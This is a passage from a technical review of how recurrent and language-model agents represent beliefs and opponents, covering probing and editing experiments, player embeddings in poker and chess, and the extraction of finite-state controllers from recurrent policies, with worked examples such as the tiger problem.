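Some of the clearest interventions on beliefs come from networks that predict sequences. Ehrlich and colleagues studied transformers that predict the signals between two interacting agents. They took a belief about one agent from a different sequence and inserted it into the part of the network that represents that belief. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original predictions and those that Bayes' theorem gives for the altered belief. Mixtures of the old and new beliefs led to intermediate predictions, so the network appears to calculate its predictions from the belief instead of recalling memorised cases. The method did not work for every process they tried.

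Balcells and colleagues found similar effects in large language models continuing sequences from hidden Markov models. Targeted edits to the part of the language model that represents the belief left its predictions about as accurate as before, but substituting an unrelated belief made those predictions much less accurate.

These models only make predictions. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studies something closer to decision-making, a language model trained to make recommendations as a Bayesian assistant would. The researchers replaced the model's encoded belief and checked whether its recommendation changed when the Bayesian assistant's would have. Replacing the belief scored 0.77, on a scale where a model that never changes its recommendation scores 0.5. Adding a steering direction to the hidden state, a weaker kind of edit,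 scored at most 0.59. Both methods worked only in the layers from which a probe could decode the belief.

In games, the link from belief to action can be weak. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three open language models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. In one game, the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent whose fixed strategy it had to infer. In another, it played a form of three-player poker with 20 cards. Linear probes recovered information about opponents' strategies and cards, usually more accurately than the models reported it when asked. But steering the hidden states towards particular beliefs had only a weak effect on the models' actions. Choosing the best action for the decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games.

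Sobotka and colleagues also trained linear predictors on the facts stated in the prompt. These predictors did almost as well as the probes at estimating an opponent's strategy, which is close to a count of past actions. They did little better than chance on harder quantities, such as the opponent's type, so the models must have done some of the inference. Still, a probe trained on the correct answers extracts as much information as it can from the hidden state. The gap in payoffs may mean that the models did not use all of this information, rather than that they held one definite belief and acted against it.

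Okcu and colleagues had a language model look for a key on a fully visible grid, and compared edits to its hidden state with edits to its written reasoning. A probe could decode how decided the model was from the part of the hidden state they chose. Adding a direction associated with a particular action to that part produced the action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the entire hidden state over the last 12 words or word fragments with one from another decision produced that decision's action in 20.8% of cases.

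Editing the text had a much larger effect than editing the hidden state. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence recommending the model's second choice. The sentence always changed the model's preferred action when the model had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and did so in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. The researchers caution that the failed edits to the hidden state do not prove that the model ignores the information there. The model still had access to the prompt and the earlier reasoning, so it could have recovered whatever an edit had changed.

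Edits are simpler when a model has explicit beliefs. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that predicts actions from a set of probabilities. Reversing confident beliefs, for instance by changing a probability below 0.2 to 1, often changed the predicted action. Moving probabilities near 0.5 to 0 or 1 had very little effect. The paper concludes that confident beliefs have more influence, but the edits to them were also larger, changing a probability by more than 0.8, compared with at most 0.6 for the uncertain beliefs.

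None of these experiments is a full counterpart of the tiger test. A full counterpart would need a recurrent agent trained on reward under partial observability, an exact belief to compare with its hidden state, and an edit to that belief that changed the agent's later actions as predicted.

### Hidden states that settle into loops

Another approach is to study how the hidden state changes over time without first working out what it represents. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent agents built on simple recurrent networks, GRUs, or Mamba, a newer state-space model. Some agents navigated 10 × 10 mazes but could see only the nine squares around them. Others played Procgen games, which have randomly generated levels.

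In each trial, an agent repeats the same maze or level several times. Its position returns to the start after each episode, but its hidden state carries over, so it can use what it has learned. Once the agent had settled on a route, after a few episodes, its hidden state traced a closed loop in all three architectures, ending each episode almost exactly where it had begun. When the researchers disturbed the hidden state, it usually returned to the loop. A loop that attracts nearby paths is called a limit cycle.

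To measure stability, Li and colleagues ran an agent twice from almost the same starting point. If δₖ is the distance between the two runs after k steps, the measure is:

λ = the average of log(δₖ₊₁ ÷ δₖ) over many steps

The runs come together if λ is negative and move apart if it is positive. If the distance halves at every step, λ is log 0.5, or −0.69. If it shrinks by 1% at every step, λ is only −0.01, but after the 1,000 steps that Li and colleagues used, 0.004% of the original difference remains. λ was mostly negative for trained networks and positive for untrained ones. Recovery took much longer in the games Bossfight and Bigfish, where moving enemies or prey keep changing what the agent sees.

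This kind of stability is not always desirable in a memory. Suppose a disturbance adds 0.1 to the tiger agent's log-odds. Later growls add the same amounts to the disturbed and undisturbed runs, so the difference stays at 0.1 and λ is zero until the agent opens a door. A memory that steadily erased such differences would also erase evidence from earlier growls.

The design of the trials helps to explain the loops, because each reset repeats the same sequence of observations once an agent has settled on a route. Li and colleagues prove that if a network's inputs repeat and it shrinks differences between hidden states at every step, its hidden state must converge to a loop. For example, if each step shrinks differences to at most 90% of their previous size and an episode lasts 20 steps, at most about 12% of a disturbance remains after one episode.

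Li and colleagues argue that resets alone cannot explain their findings. They started a trained network from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly fed it the observations from one successful route. Many of the hidden states settled into loops that produced different actions from those taken on the route. Such a loop could not persist in real play, because its actions would lead to different observations. Only some of the loops produced the route's actions, and untrained networks had no such loops.

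They also tested whether the agent uses the information in a loop. Loops for similar routes lay close together, and the researchers identified the dimensions of the hidden state most closely related to the route. Agents normally took about 250 steps to settle on the best route. Agents that started with the values of those dimensions from the best route's loop, and random values in all other dimensions, took about 50. Randomising only the route-related dimensions removed the advantage.

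This is good evidence that the agents act on that part of the hidden state, but not that this part contains a belief. The researchers chose the dimensions because they matched the agent's routes, so the dimensions could encode a familiar route without encoding the probability that any given square is blocked. Li and colleagues acknowledge that tasks without repeated episodes may produce other patterns, such as a fixed point or chaotic movement. In the tiger problem, each episode has a new random sequence of growls, so an agent could track the belief perfectly without its hidden state settling into a loop.

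## What does a player embedding reveal about how the player decides?

A player embedding could help someone recognise a player, describe the player's style, predict the payoff from facing that player, or state the player's decision rule. An embedding that helps with one of these tasks may not help with the others, even in Kuhn poker, one of the smallest poker games. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. In a single round of betting, each can add one more chip. A player who faces a bet calls or folds, and if nobody folds, the higher card wins.

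An embedding that separates players well may be a poor guide to beating them. Suppose the opponent acts first, always bets with a king, never bets with a queen, and bluffs with a jack with probability p. The agent holds the queen and the opponent bets. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king, so its expected payoff is 2(p − 1) ÷ (p + 1), which is better than folding only if p is greater than one third. The agent should therefore fold to an opponent who bluffs with 30% of jacks and call one who bluffs with 40%, but it takes many hands to tell them apart. An opponent who bluffs with 90% of jacks is easy to tell from one who bluffs with 40%, but the agent should call both.

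### Recognising an opponent and exploiting one

In *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in four games. Besides Kuhn poker, they used Leduc poker, which adds a shared card and a second round of betting; Liar's Dice, in which players make claims about dice they cannot all see; and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which players cannot see each other's marks. For each game, they trained encoders on 500 policies and tested them on another 500.

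Their trajectory encoder is a transformer that turns a record of a policy's play into 128 numbers. It learns from pairs of records in which the same policy faces different opponents. If zᵢ and zⱼ are the embeddings of such a pair, the loss is:

−log(exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ) ÷ t) ÷ Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ) ÷ t))

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, t is a constant, and the sum covers every other record in the batch. The loss falls when embeddings of records from the same policy point in similar directions and embeddings of records from different policies don't. Wang and colleagues compared this encoder with Grover and colleagues' encoder, which also learns to imitate the player's actions.

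The table gives results for linear models that received only the embeddings. Chance accuracy is 0.2% for identification and 20% for sorting policies into five levels of aggression, defined by how often they bet or raise. The payoff rows show how much the embeddings reduced squared error compared with always predicting the average payoff.

| Test | Encoder | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
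|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the policy | Trajectory | 47.9% | 57.8% | 89.5% | 97.5% |
| | Grover et al. | 25.7% | 38.9% | 76.6% | 95.8% |
| Level of aggression | Trajectory | 79.7% | 56.0% | – | – |
| | Grover et al. | 75.3% | 56.3% | – | – |
| Payoff against a random player | Trajectory | 71.1% | 27.8% | 56.6% | 9.0% |
| | Grover et al. | 72.4% | 32.3% | 67.2% | 48.5% |
| Payoff against another policy | Trajectory | 47.2% | 8.6% | 41.9% | 43.0% |
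| | Grover et al. | 51.6% | 18.7% | 49.6% | 45.3% |

The trajectory encoder recognised policies better, but Grover and colleagues' encoder predicted payoffs better. Wang and colleagues suggest that imitation preserves the action probabilities that determine payoffs, while contrastive training preserves the features that distinguish policies.

The last test does not measure exploitation, because it cannot show which response works best against which opponent. Its predictor adds a score for one policy to a score for the other, so it ranks responses in the same order whoever the opponent is. Suppose a player who always calls wins 1 against a bluffer and loses 1 against a cautious player, and a player who always folds gets the opposite results. The best additive prediction is 0 for all four pairings, although the right response depends entirely on the opponent.

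Wang and colleagues tested exploitation more directly by choosing a counter-strategy for each of 50 new opponents from a library of 450 policies. They predicted each policy's payoff against a new opponent by averaging its payoffs against known opponents, weighted by their similarity to the new one. For example, if a policy earned 0.6 against an opponent with a weight of 0.8 and 0.1 against an opponent with a weight of 0.2, its predicted payoff would be 0.5. The table compares the resulting payoffs with those of simpler choices.

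| How the counter-strategy was chosen | Liar's Dice | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.006 | −0.221 |
| Same policy every time, the best on average | 0.343 | 0.923 |
| From trajectory embeddings | 0.351 | 0.935 |
| Best policy in the library for each opponent | 0.538 | 1.899 |

In Liar's Dice, the embeddings beat the fixed choice in nine of ten runs but closed only 4% of the gap between it and the best possible choice. In Leduc poker, they closed about 1% of the gap, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Grover and colleagues' encoder did no better than the fixed choice because it gave nearly all the policies similar embeddings, which made the weighted average almost an ordinary average.

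Wang and colleagues conclude that the embeddings contain enough information to recognise an opponent but not enough to exploit one. Alternatively, the information might be there but cosine similarity might be the wrong way to extract it. To check this, they trained a linear map on the Liar's Dice library so that policies would count as similar when the same responses did well against both. The learned similarity correlated at 0.70 with the true similarity in payoffs, but counter-strategies chosen with it earned 0.347, no more than before.

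This supports their conclusion but does not settle it. They measured the correlation of 0.70 on the same policies they used to train the map, so it may have been lower for new opponents. The map was also linear, and a more flexible one might have recovered more. Elsewhere they claim only that a linear method cannot recover similarity in payoffs from these embeddings. This narrower claim fits the evidence better.

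Wang and colleagues had more success with embeddings learned together with the policies themselves. In this method, called neural population learning, one network plays every policy, and the embedding selects which one. They trained a responder that received the opponent's embedding. In Leduc poker it earned 0.260, compared with 0.080 for a responder trained with random embeddings and 0.924 for the best possible responses. The results varied widely across three runs, and they are not directly comparable with those in the tables because the opponents came from a different population.

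The main tests used neural networks with random weights, which had never learned to play. With the usual random settings, nearly all these networks checked a jack in Kuhn poker about half the time, so Wang and colleagues widened the settings to make the policies more varied. That should also make the policies easier to tell apart. In some payoff tests, they instead used Kuhn policies trained to beat mixtures of earlier ones, and the trajectory encoder's reduction in error fell from 71% to 20% against a random player and from 47% to 19% against another policy. Most of the games are also small. Kuhn poker has 12 distinct situations in which a player must act, Leduc poker has 936 and Liar's Dice has about 1,000, although Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe has about 500,000.

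Wang and colleagues propose training encoders on payoffs. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a related approach, training an encoder to predict the agent's own future rewards. A linear classifier could still identify the opponent from the encoder's embeddings, more accurately than from those of an untrained encoder. In Kuhn poker, the classifier's accuracy with the untrained encoder was close to chance, so the information about identity came from training.

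### Recognising chess players

Small individual differences are enough to identify chess players from their moves, though they might be harder to tell apart than random networks because they are all trying to win and study many of the same ideas. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) starts from Maia, a network that predicts the moves of typical human players at a given rating, and trains a separate copy for each of 400 players. Each copy predicted its player's moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best-matched version of Maia. To identify who played a set of games, the researchers ran all 400 models and chose the one that predicted the most moves correctly. With 100 games, this method identified the right player 98% of the time.

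Suppose the 100 games contain 3,000 of the player's moves. A model that predicts 56% of them gets 1,680 right and one that predicts 52% gets 1,560, while the standard deviation of each total is only about 27. The 120-move gap is large by comparison, so the better model is easy to identify even though it gets about 44% of the moves wrong. Recognition was slightly more accurate, at 98.9%, when the researchers used only blunders, so players differ in their mistakes as well as their good moves.

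*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) argues that move accuracy ignores the natural variation in how people play. If a player opens with one move 60% of the time and another 40%, a model that always predicts the more common move is right 60% of the time. A model that plays both moves in the correct proportions is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), though it describes the player better.

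*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the separate models with a single encoder, which turns each game into a vector of 512 numbers. A player's embedding is the average of the vectors from their games. The encoder was tested on players who were not in its training data, using 100 games from each. It picked the right player from 2,844 candidates 98% of the time with whole games and 86% of the time with only the moves from move 15 onward.

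The openings were removed because players memorise them. A simple count of five opening moves identified 93% of the same players, but contains nothing about how they choose a move in an unfamiliar position. The same count from move 15 onwards identified only 24%, so the encoder must have found subtler regularities in the later moves. Skill alone does not explain the encoder's success, because it was right 93% of the time among players with similar ratings.

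The encoder did much worse with top players, identifying 31% of them from 2,157 candidates. This may be partly because it was trained on amateurs. Another possible reason, given by Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) in *Mixture of Masters*, is that grandmasters all have a broad repertoire and often converge on the most accurate moves, which makes their individual styles hard to isolate.

Later work needs less data or covers more people. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) fits an embedding to a new player from 20 games, which raises the accuracy of move predictions by 1.9 percentage points. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) identified players from a pool of 47,864 with 94.4% accuracy, using 100 games that included the openings. Its embeddings also control a network that plays in each person's style.

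### What plots and coordinates mean

Researchers often inspect embeddings by plotting them in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep near neighbours close together. Wang and colleagues plotted 1,000 random Kuhn poker policies this way and coloured them by aggression. With the trajectory encoder, aggressive policies clustered at the top and passive ones at the bottom. The plot showed no pattern when the encoder compressed the policies' network weights instead of their play.

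Such a plot can show that an embedding contains information about a property the researcher already had in mind, but not what else the embedding contains or whether an agent that receives it uses that property. Distances between far-apart groups, group sizes and directions are unreliable because t-SNE distorts them to fit many dimensions into two. For the same reason, information may be present in the embedding even if the plot shows no pattern. A clear plot of a small game may also be a poor guide to larger games. A linear classifier sorted policies by aggression with 80% accuracy in Kuhn poker but only 56% in Leduc poker, where policies can differ in many more ways.

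McIlroy-Young and colleagues plotted the embeddings of top players and coloured them by preferred first move. Players with the same preference appeared close together, although the encoder had received only moves from 15 onwards. The researchers conclude that the embeddings reflect style. But the opening also determines what kinds of position arise later, so the grouping may partly reflect those positions rather than style.

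A further test supports this explanation. McIlroy-Young and colleagues split individual players' games as White by whether they opened with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. On average, the embeddings of a player's two sets of games were as far apart as the embeddings of different players. The embedding therefore depends heavily on the situations a player reaches, a problem that Kang and Narasimhan's method tries to avoid.

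Single coordinates are harder to interpret than plots. The trajectory encoder's loss depends only on the cosines between embeddings, and rotating all the embeddings together leaves every cosine unchanged. If R is a rotation matrix, then RᵀR is the identity matrix, so:

(Rz₁) · (Rz₂) = z₁ᵀ RᵀR z₂ = z₁ · z₂

Suppose a two-number embedding records aggression in its first coordinate and patience in its second, with an aggressive player at (1, 0) and a patient one at (0, 1). Rotating the embedding by 45 degrees moves them to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The loss stays the same, but each coordinate now mixes aggression with patience. The encoder can make this change by adjusting its last layer, so another training run could produce the rotated version. McIlroy-Young and colleagues' loss depends only on cosines, and the identification loss for Grover and colleagues' encoder depends on distances.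 Rotation preserves both, and Grover and colleagues' imitation network can undo the rotation in its first layer.

A direction in the embedding space can still have a meaning, and a linear probe can find it however the space is rotated, but researchers have to find it again after each training run. Some training methods favour particular axes. Variational encoders, for example, usually give each coordinate its own variance, which a rotation would disturb. This may help explain why the coordinates of ToMnet's character embedding became readable when Rabinowitz and colleagues made the embedding Gaussian.

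### Making embeddings readable

One way to find meaningful directions is to treat an embedding as a mixture of habits. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, apply this idea to recommendation systems, whose users have embeddings much like those of players:

u ≈ Σₖ wₖ dₖ

Here u is a user's embedding, dₖ is the average embedding of behaviour that follows habit k, and wₖ is that habit's share of the user's behaviour. The equation holds on average if the embedding is an average over separate actions. Similarly, if a chess player opens 60% of games with the king's pawn and 40% with the queen's pawn, McIlroy-Young and colleagues' embedding is a 60:40 mixture of the average embeddings of the two kinds of game.

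Kozaczuk and colleagues recover the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The directions can overlap, unlike coordinate axes. A language model then names each direction by comparing users who have a lot of it with users who have none. The method recovered most of the 75 known habits, such as those of a "dog lover", in a test on artificial shoppers. However, the equation assumes that each action is drawn independently from the mixture, so the weights show how common a habit is but not what prompts it, which a decision rule would have to include.

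Omi and colleagues describe a player's style by the moves the player's embedding produces. The embedding is 256 numbers that control how much a shared set of small network modules contributes to the player's model. They run this model on a fixed set of positions and use the chess program Stockfish to measure how its moves change features such as the danger to a king. To change a player's style, they average the embeddings of players who score high on a feature, subtract the average for all players, and add the difference to the player's embedding. For 2,000 random players, this raised the chosen feature and had only a modest effect on other features.

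This edit shows that a direction in the embedding affects the model's play, which a plot can't show. But the result describes the model, which predicts between 45% and 69% of a player's moves, depending on the player. A tendency to endanger kings also describes style, because it leaves out when the player endangers them.

Other researchers define the meaning of each number before they look at any player. *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation* (2025) places opponents in a space of predefined strategy features. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, calculate a fixed set of features from the course of a game, including the difficulty of each position and the quality of each move. One feature, the Lévy area, measures which of two quantities tends to change first. If difficulty rises by a and then quality rises by b, the area is ab/2.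 It is −ab/2 if quality rises first and zero if they rise steadily together.

A positive value could mean that a player becomes more accurate just after a position becomes hard, as might happen if they consult a chess engine only when they need it. This is closer to a decision rule than average accuracy is, because it links a change in play to a condition. Turk and Polson's test detected 98% of blatant cheats, but the players were simulated. A feature chosen in advance also can't reveal habits that nobody thought to measure.

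### From a vector to a rule

An embedding affects decisions only through the network that receives it, so much of the decision rule is in that network. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (*Playing Dumb*, 2026) studied this in Maia-2, a single network that imitates players at every level. Each of its embeddings represents a range of skill rather than an individual player. The researchers selected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest skill setting but plays the best move at higher ones.

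Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate at every skill setting. Jiao and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal vector into a move. At the lowest settings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. The skill embedding therefore changed which move the network chose but left most of the information needed for a good move in place. Because the new layers learned from the best moves, this result does not show how Maia-2 normally turns that information into a blunder.

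A program can state a decision rule openly. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to write game-playing programs, including a poker program that represents its opponent partly by an estimated probability of folding, f. Suppose the pot holds 4 chips and the program considers raising by 2 with a hand that would win 10% of the time if the opponent called. The expected value of raising is:

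4f + (1 − f)(0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 2) = 5.2f − 1.2

Giving up the hand is worth 0, so the program should bluff if f, the probability that the opponent folds, is above about 0.23. A reader can see from this rule which fact about the opponent matters and how it changes the decision. Against an opponent who always folds, the program learned to bluff constantly.

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can recover such a program from another player's behaviour. The targets were 75 programs for five games, including poker. The models watched each target play and could design opponents to provoke informative behaviour. They then wrote a program to reproduce the target's choices. In a game where snakes compete for food, GPT-5 inferred that one target avoided unsafe moves, headed for the nearest food and preferred vertical moves when two were equally good.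 This is a decision rule whose predictions can be tested in further games.

Across all the games, the models closed between 34% and 72% of the gap between a simple starting program and the target's behaviour, and most closed over 60% in poker. In the four other games, language models wrote counter-strategies that won more often when they were given a recovered program than when they were given only the rules, and more often still when they were given the target's real code. The targets were fixed programs of 29 to 443 lines, so a written rule was certain to exist, whereas one may not exist for a person or a neural network. Rahmani and colleagues point out that different programs can produce nearly the same behaviour, so a recovered program may predict a player's moves and help to beat them without being the rule the player follows.

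## Can a recurrent policy be replaced by a small state machine?

A recurrent network's hidden state can take an enormous number of values, but many tasks only require the agent to distinguish a few kinds of history. Researchers have therefore tried to replace recurrent policies with finite-state controllers, whose memory consists of a fixed number of nodes. A computer can calculate exactly how well such a controller performs in a known environment, which is rarely possible for a recurrent network, but a person may still be unable to follow how the controller works.

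### A controller for the tiger problem

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) defines a finite-state controller by a set of nodes N, a starting node n₀, an action function δ(a | n, o) and a memory update η(n′ | n, o). When the controller is at node n and receives observation o, δ gives the probability of each action and η gives the probability of each next node. In a deterministic controller, these probabilities are all 0 or 1.

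The optimal rule for the tiger problem is to wait until one side has two more growls than the other. A controller needs three nodes to follow this rule, and they record the number of growls on the left minus the number on the right. The controller starts at node 0 and listens, then looks up each growl in this table.

| Node | Growl on the left | Growl on the right |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Open the right-hand door, go to 0 | Listen, go to 0 |
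| 0 | Listen, go to +1 | Listen, go to −1 |
| −1 | Listen, go to 0 | Open the left-hand door, go to 0 |

This controller can be drawn as three nodes in a row, with +1 on the left. Each growl moves the controller one node towards the side the growl came from. If a growl would move it past the end of the row, it opens the opposite door and returns to the middle node. Under some definitions, the action depends only on the node, which makes the controller a Moore machine. The same rule then needs five nodes, because opening each door needs its own node.

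A finite controller cannot count without limit, as some problems require, but a computer can calculate its value exactly. Together with the environment, it forms a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Each state of the chain is a pair (s, n), and the chain moves to (s′, n′) with probability:

P(s′, n′ | s, n) = η(n′ | n, o) × Σₐ δ(a | n, o) T(s′ | s, a)

Here o is the observation the agent receives in state s. If R(s, n) is the average immediate reward, the value of each pair is:

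V(s, n) = R(s, n) + Σ P(s′, n′ | s, n) V(s′, n′)

This is one linear equation per pair, so a computer can solve for all the values together. To see how it works, take the version of the tiger problem that ends when a door opens, with a discount factor of 0.75 and the tiger on the left. Let v₀, v₊ and v₋ be the expected discounted rewards when the controller is about to listen at nodes 0, +1 and −1:

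v₀ = −1 + 0.75 × (0.85 v₊ + 0.15 v₋)

v₊ = −1 + 0.75 × (0.85 × 10 + 0.15 v₀)

v₋ = −1 + 0.75 × (0.85 v₀ − 0.15 × 100)

The solution has v₀ = 1.22, and by symmetry the value is the same when the tiger is on the right. A controller that waits for a lead of three has a value of only 0.45, because with discounting the extra listening loses more value than it gains.

### Quantising the hidden state

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted state machines from trained networks. They ran each network and recorded its hidden states and the features it computed from its observations. They then trained two autoencoders, networks that compress an input and rebuild it, one for the hidden states and one for the features. Every unit in the compressed layer had to take the value −1, 0 or +1. An ordinary tanh activation passes through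 zero too steeply for units to settle there easily, so they used one that is flat at zero:

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

Koul and colleagues inserted the autoencoders into the original network, so that its memory and observations had to pass through the discrete codes. If this lowered performance, they trained the combined network to match the original's action probabilities. They then ran the combined network again and recorded every transition between codes in a table. They used a standard algorithm to minimise the resulting state machine by merging states that lead to the same actions whatever observations follow.

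They first tested the method on problems where they knew the right answer. One was to recognise strings in which the numbers of zeros and ones are both even, which requires a machine with four states. With 16 units in the compressed layer, the extracted machine had 316 states, and minimisation reduced them to the correct four. With eight units, it had 192 states and made mistakes on 4% of strings, and minimisation reduced the states only to 115. Such errors can prevent minimisation from merging states that should be equivalent.

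They then applied the method to six deterministic Atari games. A layer of 64 three-valued units has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible codes, but in one test on Pong the network used only 373. Minimisation reduced these to three states and ten observation symbols, and the machine still achieved the maximum score of 21. Each symbol led to the same next state and action from every state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy did not need memory. The machines for Bowling and Freeway had a single observation symbol, so they followed a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen. In Freeway, the agent moved up at every step.

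The method did less well on Breakout, where the network scored 773 and the best machine scored 423. After clearing the first board, a player has to press the fire button to continue. The autoencoders reproduced this rare situation poorly, so the machine never pressed the button and ran out of time.

### What the extracted machines show

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, argued that minimisation makes these machines harder to understand because it merges logically equivalent states even if they occur in situations a person would consider unrelated. For example, one state in a minimised Pong machine covered frames from quite different moments in the game.

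Danesh and colleagues therefore started from the large, unminimised machines and simplified only the diagrams. They replaced each fixed sequence of states with a single arrow, unrolled loops that the agent repeated a fixed number of times, and merged parallel arrows between the same two states. This left only the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. One Pong machine with 384 states was reduced to a single decision point, where the policy chose between three loops once per round.

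Danesh and colleagues found that the network had learned to base the choice on tiny differences in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. To test whether this mattered, they used functional pruning, which removes a branch from a decision point, sends the machine down the most common branch instead, and keeps the change if the score holds up. With only one branch left, the Pong machine still scored 21.

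In all seven Atari games studied, every policy could be reduced to a fixed list of actions that ignored the screen. For example, one Space Invaders machine had 102 decision points, and pruning removed them all without lowering its score of 1,820. Danesh and colleagues obtained similar results with agents trained with R2D2.

In a game that always runs the same way, the elapsed time and the contents of the screen can each be worked out from the other. A policy can rely on either, which is why this result appears to contradict the earlier conclusion that Pong requires observations but not memory. A small machine that uses one of them therefore does not show which one the network relied on. Pruning does not show this either, because it changes the policy. Danesh and colleagues compare the policy before pruning to a driver who chooses between two equally good roads according to whether the temperature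 is odd or even. The driver does use the temperature, but would arrive just as quickly by always taking the same road.

Observations mattered more in tasks with randomness. In CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, a pruned machine with two decision points achieved the maximum score. It switched from pushing left to pushing right once the pole's velocity became positive, and used both the velocity and the angle to decide when to switch back. This is close to a decision rule, but the agent could observe the velocity directly, so the task gives little evidence about memory.

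Lunar Lander was much harder to simplify. Pruning reduced one machine from 195 decision points to 184, and its score fell from 180.4 to 172.2. Minimisation produced a machine with 41 states and a score of 165, but Danesh and colleagues could not interpret it. In versions of the Atari games with added randomness, different episodes mostly used different states. Danesh and colleagues suggest that either their method was inadequate or the networks had stored many separate action sequences instead of a general strategy.

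### Learning a controller from behaviour

A controller can also be extracted from a policy's behaviour alone. Two histories can share a node if the policy would act the same way after both, whatever observations followed. In the tiger problem, a growl on the left followed by one on the right can share a node with an empty history. A single growl on the left needs a different node, because another growl on the left would then make the agent open a door, whereas after an empty history it would make the agent listen again.

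*Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle to plans produced by a belief-based planner. Its algorithm looks up the plan's actions after particular observation sequences and builds a controller from those actions. It then compares the controller with the plan. If the two differ on a sequence, it uses that sequence to add detail to the controller, and it repeats the process until they match. In one case, it reduced a plan with 4,517 belief states to a controller with 12 nodes.

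Bork and colleagues also filled in choices that the planner had left undecided when it stopped exploring. In a task where a robot must avoid holes in a grid, the plan succeeded with probability 0.75. Copying what the controller did elsewhere after the same observation raised this to 0.90, while choosing whatever made the controller smallest lowered it to 0.67. They described their small controllers as explainable based on size and structure, but did not test this with readers.

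Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, extracted controllers from recurrent networks and verified them exactly. Carr and other colleagues had already extracted such controllers in 2019, but had designed the controllers' memory by hand. The 2020 method adapts Koul and colleagues' technique to extract the memory too, and checks the controllers with a model checker, a program that calculates whether a system meets a stated requirement. In the paper's introductory example, an agent must reach a goal with probability at least 0.9 from states that look alike. A one-node controller that always moves up succeeds with probability one third, but a two-node controller that alternates between up and down meets the requirement.

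When a controller fails, the model checker finds which combinations of node and state are responsible. Carr and colleagues train the network further if the controller's choices there are nearly random, and add nodes if the choices strongly favor particular actions. In a grid with 625 states, a 16-node controller reached the goal at an average cost of 35.3, compared with 531.1 for a controller from the 2019 method. The networks learned from demonstrations by a policy that could see the underlying state, so, like QMDP, they did not learn to act to gather information.

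Lexpop, a system by Hudák and colleagues, trains an LSTM agent by reinforcement learning. It then runs the agent for about a million steps, records its observations and actions, and extracts a controller from the record in one of two ways.

The first uses an existing algorithm, Alergia. It arranges the recorded histories in a tree, where histories that begin the same way share a branch, and merges points in the tree if the agent's later behaviour does not differ significantly between them. Suppose the agent listened 96 times out of 100 at one point and 93 times out of 100 at another. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from equal rates, is 0.87. This is below the usual significance threshold of 3.84, so the algorithm can merge the points if their later behaviour is also compatible. If the counts were 96 and 70, the statistic would be 24 and the algorithm would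 keep the points separate. Real differences are easy to miss when histories are rare. Counts of five out of five and three out of five give a statistic of 2.5, which is below the threshold.

The other method trains a surrogate network with a discrete memory layer to imitate the recorded actions. The researchers set the maximum number of nodes in advance. At each step, the network computes a score for each possible next node, p, and turns the scores into weights:

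y = softmax((p + g) ÷ τ)

The random numbers g make the choice of node vary, with higher-scoring nodes chosen more often. The lower the temperature τ, the closer the result is to choosing a single node. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and no random numbers, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 when τ is 1, but the first node has almost all the weight when τ is 0.1. Training can adjust the scores at any positive temperature, so Lexpop lowers τ gradually. Afterwards, it feeds every combination of node and observation through the network and records the results in a table. In Koul and colleagues' design, by contrast, the number of possible memory states triples with each extra unit.

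### Lexpop's results

Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with SAYNT, a leading planner that combines exploring beliefs with searching for small controllers. Each had about 30 minutes per problem. The table gives results for six of the seven problems. Higher values are better throughout, and the values for the last three problems are probabilities of reaching a goal. The network's value is estimated from simulations, while the other values are exact for each controller.

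| Problem | States | SAYNT | Lexpop's network | Controller from merging | Controller from discrete memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
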